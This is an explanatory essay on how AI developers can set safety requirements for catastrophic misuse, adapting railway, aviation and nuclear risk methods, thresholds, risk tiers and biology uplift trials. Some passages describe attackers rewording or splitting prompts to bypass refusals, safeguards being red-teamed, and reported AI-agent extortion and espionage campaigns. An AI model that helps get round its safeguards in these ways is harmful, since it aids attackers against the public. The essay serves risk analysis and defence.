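# How safety requirements for AI developers can be set when risks cannot be quantified

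## Safety requirements and the three routes to them

A safety requirement is a property that a system, or the way people operate it, must have for its risk to be acceptable. For example, a bridge support must withstand a collision of a certain force. Engineers in railways, aviation and nuclear power write such requirements before a system goes into use and have established ways of arguing that the requirements are strict enough. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has no comparable tradition, but its developers must still decide what has to be true before they release each new model.

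An AI model might help someone cause mass harm, for example by guiding a person with modest training through making a biological weapon. Safety requirements have to specify what a company must do before releasing such a model, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. The likelihood is hard to estimate because there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks, and much depends on people and tools outside the company's control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities vary with the context, the prompts and the tools that people connect to them.

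Safety engineers can assess a risk without assigning it a probability. They often accept a risk without estimating it at all, and when they do estimate it, they do not always use numbers.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the law under which companies in the European Union assess the safety of changes to the railway. The regulation defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. For AI, "harm" is a better word than "accident" because it also covers deliberate attacks. A model that will explain to any user how to make a pathogen more transmissible is a hazard in this sense, even if nobody ever asks it to.

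Risk combines how often harm is expected to occur with how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues use a similar definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety standards, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The risk of catastrophic misuse is hard to quantify mostly because its frequency is hard to estimate. A developer can describe the hazard in detail and say a fair amount about how bad the outcome would be, but still have no defensible figure for how often to expect it.

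A risk acceptance criterion is the standard for judging whether a risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. It may be a number, such as a maximum failure rate, or a rule about how much effort to reduce the risk is enough. Safety measures make a hazard occur less often or make its consequences less severe, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) uses the term in the same sense in its account of the EU's AI law. Some residual risk nearly always remains, so the practical question is whether it meets the criterion. The resulting safety requirements may be qualitative or quantitative under the Commission's definition.

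### The procedure in railway law

Regulation 402/2013 applies when a company (the "proposer") wants to make a significant change to the railway's equipment, operations or organisation. Its purpose is partly commercial, since a common method also stops incumbents from using safety as a respectable excuse to keep competitors out, as *Managing Change* (Dacre and Lane, 2014), a paper from the British rail safety body RSSB, explains. To decide whether a change is significant, the proposer considers the credible worst case, the novelty and complexity of the change, whether anyone could monitor and reverse it afterwards, and the combined effect of earlier small changes.

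The assessment proper starts by defining the system: its purpose and functions, its boundary, its interfaces with other systems, the environment it will work in, its existing safety measures, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. This step is already difficult for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that a system's hazards lie in its environment, and that the developer of a foundation model (a model on which others build many different applications) may not know what that environment will be. They think reasoning from the worst case is a plausible way around this, but they would also want developers to examine representative everyday uses.

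Next, a competent team with wide-ranging expertise identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record. The team may set aside a hazard whose risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, but the combined contribution of all the hazards it sets aside must stay below a defined share of the overall risk. The European Railway Agency's *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2022), guidance on the Regulation's predecessor, explains that without this cap a proposer could split one serious hazard into many small ones that each look negligible. Its illustrative limits are 1% of the maximum tolerable risk for each hazard set aside and 10% of the overall risk for all of them together.

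For each hazard that remains, the proposer chooses among three routes to an acceptable risk:

- It can apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that, correctly applied, controls one or more specific hazards. If the code is relevant and widely recognised, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis.
- It can compare the system with a reference system, one already proven in use to be acceptably safe, with similar functions and working conditions. The new system must then be at least as safe.
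- It can estimate the risk explicitly, by working out the frequency and severity of harm for the system itself and judging the result against a risk acceptance criterion.

The company that proposes the change chooses the route. An independent assessor later examines the work but may not impose a route. The company must show that it has applied its chosen route adequately and consistently. Companies often mix routes within one project, and even within what first looked like one hazard. In the agency's example, a hazard has two independent causes, a design error and a maintenance error. The company splits the hazard in two, controls the design error through a code of practice, and may need another route for the maintenance error.

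The proposer needs explicit risk estimation only for hazards that neither codes of practice nor reference systems cover. The agency expects this need to arise when a system is entirely new or departs from the available codes and reference systems. A frontier model with a new dangerous ability seems to be such a case. Operators know from experience that the residual risk under established codes and existing systems is acceptable. An estimate rests instead on experts' judgement and assumptions. Only a period of operation can confirm it, and nobody would want to test an estimate of mass harm that way.

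Each route produces a set of possible safety measures. Some prevent the hazard or its causes, and others stop it from becoming an accident or limit the damage. The measures the proposer selects become the safety requirements. The hazard record then lists, for each hazard, the measures, the assumptions behind them, the route chosen and the organisation responsible.

Before the change takes effect, each responsible organisation must demonstrate that it meets its requirements, through testing, inspection, analysis or some combination. If the demonstration reveals a new hazard, such as a paint that would give off toxic gas in a fire, the proposer goes back to the assessment. Experience in aviation suggests that the requirements themselves need the most scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements.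 They argue that the failures come from requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the developers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

Finally, an independent assessment body examines the results and how the proposer applied the process. Unless the law already designates a body, the proposer appoints one, which may be part of its own organisation if it is independent and competent. The body delivers a report, and the proposer decides how to act on the conclusions. The proposer must justify in writing any disagreement with them, and signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level.

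### A footbridge by all three routes

Dacre and Lane use the building of a station footbridge to illustrate this procedure. They simplified the case from real British decisions taken under the earlier version of the Regulation, which offered the same three routes. Accessibility rules require the company that manages the infrastructure to give passengers with reduced mobility a safe way across the tracks. A subway would be prohibitively expensive, so the company plans a bridge. It then focuses mainly on the hazard that a derailed train might strike a bridge support.

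The code of practice for this hazard is the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. They specify the impact forces that a structure within five metres of the centre line of the track should resist. The company could design the supports to those values and close the hazard without estimating anything. But the forces are large and compliance can be expensive, and the company doubts that the expense is justified at this station. The Eurocodes permit a risk assessment as an alternative.

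So the company looks for a reference system. It has recently built basic bridges at other stations, none of which meets the Eurocode values. But the speed of passing trains and the curve of the track make the risk at this station potentially greater, and the company concludes that the other bridges are not similar enough. Dacre and Lane add that even a closely similar bridge's service history would probably not have been enough on its own, because footbridges fail so rarely that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The company would also have needed evidence that sound safety engineering went into the older bridge.

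The remaining route is explicit estimation. The company starts from the basic bridge and considers three improvements: stronger supports that still fall short of the Eurocode values, a wall that meets them, and a long-span bridge with no supports near the track. It uses a model published by the International Union of Railways, which does not account for curvature, so the company adjusts the derailment figures by expert judgement. It then converts the expected reduction in deaths and injuries into money, using the official British value of preventing a fatality, and compares the result with the cost.

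The stronger supports yield benefits worth half of what they cost. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not justify them, but British law requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Given the uncertainty in the model, the company judges that a ratio of 0.5 is not grossly disproportionate, and it strengthens the supports. The wall would return only a tenth of its additional cost, so the company rejects it. The long-span bridge would eliminate the hazard, but the company sees no business case for going beyond its legal duty. In this example, the company used the cost-benefit ratio to help set the requirement but did not treat it as decisive, and uncertainty about the ratio favoured the safer design.

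### Estimation without numbers

A published model and national accident data were available for the footbridge, but many changes have neither. The European Commission's Regulation, as amended in 2015, allows proposers to estimate risks quantitatively, qualitatively or, when necessary, in both ways. It does include numerical failure rates, but as design targets for the functions of technical systems such as electronic equipment.

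Another of Dacre and Lane's examples uses no probabilities. An infrastructure manager and a train operator plan to run a region's railway under a combined management structure. No code of practice covers such an alliance, and no earlier British alliance could serve as a reference system, so the infrastructure manager turns to explicit estimation. Managers and front-line staff identify hazards in structured workshops. The project team finds it hard to rank the hazards by vulnerability and often has to rely on collective "gut feeling". Further workshops settle the controls for the periods before, during and after the change, including a check that new post holders have been briefed on their duties. The independent assessor attends throughout, and a review committee reports every six months once the new organisation is running.

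A risk assessment without numbers still fully counts as explicit risk estimation. A developer that cannot put a probability on mass harm can therefore still assess the risk and derive requirements from the assessment, though the assessment may not be reliable enough to justify a release. Managers can watch a reorganisation closely and correct it as they go, but developers may have no such chance after releasing a model that gives an attacker decisive help. Gut feeling is a weak basis for releasing such a model. The Regulation also requires an explicit estimate to be accurate enough to support the decision, even if it contains no numbers.

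### Safety frameworks

Developers of frontier AI set out their own version of this reasoning in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. These frameworks typically name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards such as access limits or stronger protection of the model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run a copy). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some frameworks include basic risk matrices, and some refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The same report describes risk management for general-purpose AI as nascent. Bloomfield and Rushby are more critical, having found no mention in the company and national frameworks they examined of standard engineering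 devices such as an independent component that checks the system while it runs.

Readers can use the three routes to check how a document of this kind justifies treating the residual risk from each danger as acceptable. The developer may have followed a recognised set of rules, shown that the model is no more dangerous than something already in use, or made its own estimate of the risk and compared it with a criterion. The justification may differ from one danger to the next. If readers can't find one, the developer has only asserted that the risk is acceptable.

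Developers do not generally organise their frameworks around these three routes, and AI law does not require them to. The routes come from railway engineering. The case for applying them to AI is that, according to the Commission, companies have used all three successfully on the railways, in other modes of transport and in other industries.

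## Numerical targets for acceptable risk

An explicit risk estimate has to be compared with a criterion, and in several industries that criterion is a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk thresholds" for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It found such limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and space launches, but frontier AI companies did not appear to have clear ones.

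Most regulators seem to have copied their numerical targets from another industry or country. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few systematically weighed harms against benefits. Shipping regulators, for example, used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit to society per death risked, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as advances in basic science.

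### Aviation: one objective, many shares

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight-hour. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, words this as a requirement that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable".

The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for each failure condition is derived from an overall objective for the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives that objective as less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all systems together, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use a hundredth of the total, which is 10⁻⁹. An engineer designing one system can work to that target, whereas meeting the overall objective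 also depends on the other systems. But the 100 is an assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each only just meeting its target, would miss the overall objective by a factor of ten.

How strict a target is depends on its unit as well as its number. A target per flight-hour allows more accidents as traffic grows. At 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, 10 million hours of flying produce one accident on average, and 30 million hours produce three. A target per year allows the same number however much traffic grows. An AI model's use may grow tenfold in a year, and a limit per conversation would then allow ten times as many incidents in total, while a limit per year would allow no more than before.

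Aircraft designers cannot rely on the one-in-a-billion target alone. Under the 1988 circular, a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight, and designers usually need to combine several fail-safe techniques. The FAA also exempts some equipment from the probability requirement. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains that so many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of the various scenarios. For escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA therefore requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability.

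### The railway criterion

The European Commission's 2013 railway Regulation uses the same figure. If a technical system's failure could credibly lead directly to a catastrophe, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

Two years later, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) kept this figure but limited it to cases where the likely accident would affect a large number of people and kill several of them. It added a less demanding figure of 10⁻⁷ per operating hour for accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one. Because these design targets cover only technical systems, member states may not use them as overall targets for their railways. A company may work to a less demanding target if it can show that some barrier outside the system, such as an operating procedure, makes up the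 difference.

Meeting the numerical target is not enough here either. Failure rates suit components that break at random, but some failures recur whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises. The Commission calls these systematic failures, and the company must control them through recognised safety and quality processes that are as rigorous as the target requires. A prompt that reliably bypasses a model's refusals resembles a systematic failure. Once one attacker finds it, others can reuse it, so the model's average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack.

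### Three bands

Regulators in many industries use two risk thresholds instead of one. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) for each year that a plant operates, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million (10⁻⁶).

The two limits create three bands. In the unacceptable band, the operator must reduce the risk, whatever that costs, or stop. In the broadly acceptable band, the operator need do no more. The band between them is usually called tolerable, and there the operator may go ahead but must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Cost does not affect the upper limit, but it does affect how much the operator must do below it. With a single limit, an operator just under it would have no reason to improve.

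These nuclear figures concern the risk to an individual, and a limit of that kind can permit very large disasters. For example, few people would find it acceptable for a country of 60 million to suffer an attack that kills 60,000 people at random once every thousand years on average. Yet the chance of an attack in any given year is one in a thousand, and each person's chance of being killed in it is also one in a thousand, so each person's annual risk is one in a million, which is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band.

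Many regulators limit societal risk, the risk that a single event kills a group of people, separately from the risk to any one individual. They often plot these limits as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths, so that larger accidents must be rarer. Societal limits are the closer model for catastrophic misuse of AI, but regulators agree on them much less than on individual limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. The most lenient figure came from British limits on transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A regulator copying an existing limit for AI could therefore defend choices that differ by a factor of 100,000.

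### An illustrative allocation for AI

If society decided to tolerate one catastrophe of a given size from AI misuse every 10,000 years, the total tolerated risk would be 10⁻⁴ a year, or about a 1% chance per century. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

No single developer can be responsible for the whole total, so somebody has to divide it. With ten developers, each may contribute 10⁻⁵ a year. If each offers five models, a model's share is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If each model presents four hazards, such as help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons and with cyberattacks, then each hazard in each model gets 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one catastrophe per two million years. Other divisions give very different answers:

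| | Coarse division | Middle division | Fine division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Models per developer | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Hazards per model | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of shares | 16 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Each share, per year | 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One catastrophe per | 160,000 years | 2 million years | 10 million years |

Society tolerates the same total risk in every column, but the requirement for a single model and hazard varies by a factor of more than 60.

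The developer must then turn its share into a requirement on safeguards. Suppose experts expect ten serious attempts a year to misuse a model for a particular hazard, and that without safeguards one attempt in a hundred would succeed because of the model's help. The result would be one catastrophe every ten years. To meet the middle share, the safeguards could fail in no more than one of every 200,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed. Under the coarse division, the limit would be one in 16,000.

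Regulators can divide a total risk limit equally among hazards or set one limit for all of them combined. US regulators once limited the risk of a rocket launch separately for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, at 30 × 10⁻⁶ each. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a combined limit of 10⁻⁴, as Koessler and colleagues recount. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from one hazard if it reduced the risk from another. An AI developer with a combined limit could do the same, for example by accepting slightly more cyber risk in return for stricter biological safeguards.

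The number of shares also changes over time. When an eleventh developer enters the market, either the other ten give up part of their allowance or the total rises. A model with public weights keeps using up its share after its developer has moved on, because nobody can recall the copies. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that running a global service carries its own risks, such as distributing a faulty update, and that these use up part of the allowance and make the demands on everything else stricter.

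A more basic problem is that dividing society's total acceptable risk into shares assumes that each catastrophe can be attributed to one model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, for dangers that exist without AI, a limit should usually apply to marginal risk, the increase that the model causes, and that the model must at least pass a "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without it. But suppose ten developers offer equally helpful models. An attacker whom one model refuses can go to the next, so each developer can truthfully claim that the harm would have happened anyway. Society can then exceed its total even though every developer stays within its share, so an allocation can only work if someone tracks the combined risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) observes that discussion of risk management often focuses on individual companies, although society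 accepts the risk from all of them collectively.

### Severity without a probability

AI law so far contains numbers, but none that set an acceptable probability of harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched scenarios, but they leave open whether an annual risk of one in a thousand, or one in a million, is material.

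A severity figure like this determines which events a developer must consider, but not when the developer has done enough. No capable model would meet a requirement that it could not possibly contribute to 50 deaths. If the requirement allowed some risk, the developer would still need to know what likelihood is too high. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training identifies models that deserve extra scrutiny, and Koessler and colleagues argue that such thresholds should serve only as an initial filter because the amount of computation is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

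The same gap exists in company policy. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether a capability might cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. The researchers worry that this makes capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. Thresholds could also be too lax, because a developer that has never stated what likelihood of harm is unacceptable can dismiss a grave danger as speculative.

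### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to decide on a release by comparing a risk estimate with a number and following the result. They propose a less direct use:

1. The company or its regulator defines a risk threshold, for example that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.
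2. The company builds risk models, which map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm. At first these may cover only a few key scenarios.
3. It uses the risk models to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold.

When the company later decides whether to release a model, it relies mainly on tests of what the model can do, which are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

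The main argument for risk thresholds is that they address what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may focus on an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't unknowingly accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. And since a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for better or cheaper ones.

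The main argument against numerical targets is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The record of past attacks is short, and companies know their models while governments have intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. A threshold stops companies from relaxing their standards later, but it also gives them a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that separate groups each assess one stage of an attack, so that no group controls the final estimate.

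A further objection is that a general-purpose technology has countless consequences, many of which its developer could neither foresee nor prevent. One answer is to define which harms count, but each limit in that definition affects the result. A threshold that covers only harm within 12 months, for instance, would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

The indirect method still requires the same uncertain probabilities to set a capability threshold. However, people can estimate them before a launch, when outsiders have time to criticise the estimates, and other considerations can correct the result. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design such as redundancy, but not determine them. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or regulator, or run further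 tests.

Under this approach, a company may leave a capability threshold unchanged, even when estimates suggest that it permits more risk than the limit allows, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability has substantial benefits. Because the estimates are so poor, a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust them. The limit therefore offers little protection against the motivated reasoning it was meant to prevent, unless someone outside the company reviews these exceptions.

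### Quantitative risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues developed the idea further in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In one of their examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. These percentages are only illustrative, and they are far higher than the nuclear and aviation figures.

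Developers would classify a system repeatedly, starting with forecasts before training and continuing after release. A released model might move to a higher tier without changing, because a skilled group of attackers has emerged or someone has found a new way around its refusals. Classification therefore requires information about the outside world. Caputo and colleagues propose that governments supply some of it, since a company is badly placed to survey malicious groups.

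Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a company estimates how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs, then chooses any combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. Alternatively, a regulator prescribes the safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. The budget is more flexible and rewards innovation, but it requires a numerical estimate of each safeguard's effect. Caputo and colleagues think prescription may be better while the science is immature, and that protection against theft of model weights may be worth mandating whatever the cost. They add that an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier despite its safeguards if attackers can remove or bypass them.

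The memo differs most from the earlier proposal in what it recommends when risks cannot be quantified. Under the memo, developers should use quantitative tiers where the data allow. Cybersecurity is the most promising area for this because defenders already report incidents and small attacks will probably precede large ones. Where quantification is impossible, developers should define tiers by representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions of the harm below it. If they cannot do that either, they should define tiers by capabilities.

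Caputo and colleagues also propose safety buffers, margins that keep a borderline system from being placed in too low a tier. The margin grows with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. This is sensible for moderate errors but helps little when the uncertainty is extreme. In the allocation above, the middle share was 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a matching buffer would require a best estimate below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one catastrophe per two billion years, and nobody could defend an estimate that low. For catastrophic biological misuse, safety requirements would then have to be based mainly on the scenarios and capabilities.

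In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how developers can define acceptance criteria that are "meaningfully tied to harms". They found that most developers still use capability thresholds as a proxy for harm, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

### Who should choose the number

Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerable risk as a social and political issue, because how much risk is tolerable depends on who bears it and who receives the benefit. Attitudes also differ between and within societies. People seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. Bloomfield and Rushby report one judgement that people would tolerate only a hundredth as much risk of death from autonomous vehicles as from accidents that human drivers initiate. Experts can estimate how many people a technology will kill, but neither measurement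 nor expertise can settle whether people should accept those deaths, or how cautious to be when the estimate is poor.

Britain has a precedent for making the choice in public. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a public inquiry into nuclear safety considered together who bears the risks and who benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, makes such decisions. Because the method is published, anyone who disagrees with a limit can see the reasoning and argue against it. As a smaller example, the US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals.

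Developers have the most technical expertise and are closest to the models, so they have to do much of the assessment. But Caputo and colleagues argue that developers should not decide how much risk everyone else must bear. A company that releases a model earns the revenue, while most of the possible victims of a catastrophe are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Competition also pushes companies to cut corners, most strongly on the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

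Letting government set the limit does not guarantee a good one. Industry may capture the regulator, and officials would need considerable expertise to check a company's estimates. The British inquiry had an easier task in one respect, because it dealt with power stations in Britain. Attackers could use an AI model anywhere in the world, so a limit set by one government would expose people in other countries to risk without giving them a say.

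Until the public decides what risk is acceptable, each company that releases a frontier model accepts some level of risk on society's behalf, usually without stating what that level is. Koessler and colleagues therefore encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds before any regulator sets one. A company has no special authority to choose its threshold, but publishing it would give the public a number to dispute.

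## Estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse

Checking a system against a numerical target requires an estimate of how often it fails. The most direct way to get one is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

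Testing works well for modest targets. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. But confirming the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Similarly, if society will tolerate one catastrophe per 10,000 years, it would need about 30,000 years without one to confirm that it is meeting the target.

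*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether very high reliability can be shown with less testing if several teams write separate versions of a program and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities. But programmers may make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions are independent would take as much testing as the original target. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, without other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000.

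Chatbots came into wide public use in late 2022. Even if nobody has caused a catastrophe with one in the four years since, that record supports only an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. Almost everyone thinks the true rate is lower, but for reasons other than this record.

Developers can gather evidence much faster on whether their safeguards hold. In the previous section's hypothetical allocation, safeguards could fail in no more than one of every 200,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed. To demonstrate this, a developer needs to test 600,000 attempts without a failure, or about 950,000 with one failure. Automated testing might be able to run that many attempts, but the results only show how safeguards will perform in practice if the test attempts resemble what attackers will do.

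### Why misuse is harder to test than equipment

Unlike wear on a valve, an attacker searches for the conditions that cause failure. When a model refuses a request, the attacker can reword it or split it into innocent-looking parts. This undermines the assumption that trials are independent. The 600,000 test prompts might be variations on 50 basic techniques. A model that withstands one variation will probably withstand most of the others, so the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 600,000, and 50 trials without a failure support an upper bound of only 6% on the failure rate. Attackers can also look for a technique that the testers never tried, or connect the model to laboratory software that did not exist at the time of the test.

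Attackers' methods also change faster than a record of incidents can build up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that the AI company Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, but remained heavily involved in directing it. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign by itself. If an analyst had used the first case to estimate how many people a large campaign requires, the estimate would have been too high by November.

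Those analysts at least had cases to study, but there are almost no recorded mass-casualty attacks with AI-designed or AI-assisted pathogens, so nobody can calculate a base rate and adjust it.

### What developers can measure

Developers can measure some parts of the problem. They can score a model on virology questions, run a trial of how much the model helps people with a task, and count how often its safeguards fail against a team of testers. To turn these results into a probability of catastrophe, they would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often, and what follows when an attempt succeeds, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

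Even the measurable parts of the estimate are difficult to interpret. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, and finding out required testing novices in a laboratory.

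*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received objectives but no instructions for reaching them, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was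 in.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the group with models.

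After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that access lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices many times more likely to succeed at this kind of work, but it does not show that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core sequence, their statistical model gives a range of 0.69 to 2.35 for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without. Applied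 to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that range runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about nine.

The participants also had little in common with a determined attacker. They had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Someone planning an attack might practise for longer, have laboratory training already, or use specialised biological tools. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anybody to carry out the whole process. A real attacker would have to complete every stage, so the chance of success without AI is presumably far below 6.6%, and multiplying it by 1.4 would add very little. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

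Later evidence has made the size of the uplift less certain. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they did better than experts who had only the internet. Language models alone often did better still, so the novices were not using them to full effect. A risk analyst could cite Zhang's trial for an uplift of about four or the laboratory trial for an uplift of 1.4. The laboratory trial tested skills closer to those an attacker needs, but its participants struggled to use the tools well.

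The laboratory trial's weak result may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. The usual explanation for the result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If bad advice was also a cause, better models would remove part of the obstacle, and the paper found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. More accurate advice does not guarantee success in the lab, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published yet.

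### From a scenario to a number

Analysts who still want a probability build a risk model. They choose a scenario, divide the path from the AI model to the harm into steps, and ask experts for a number and a range for each step. A computer then draws a random value from each range, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible risk levels instead of a single figure. Nuclear engineers have long used methods of this kind, which they call probabilistic risk assessment. Ziosi and colleagues point to a 2025 paper by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation to identify and analyse AI risks systematically.

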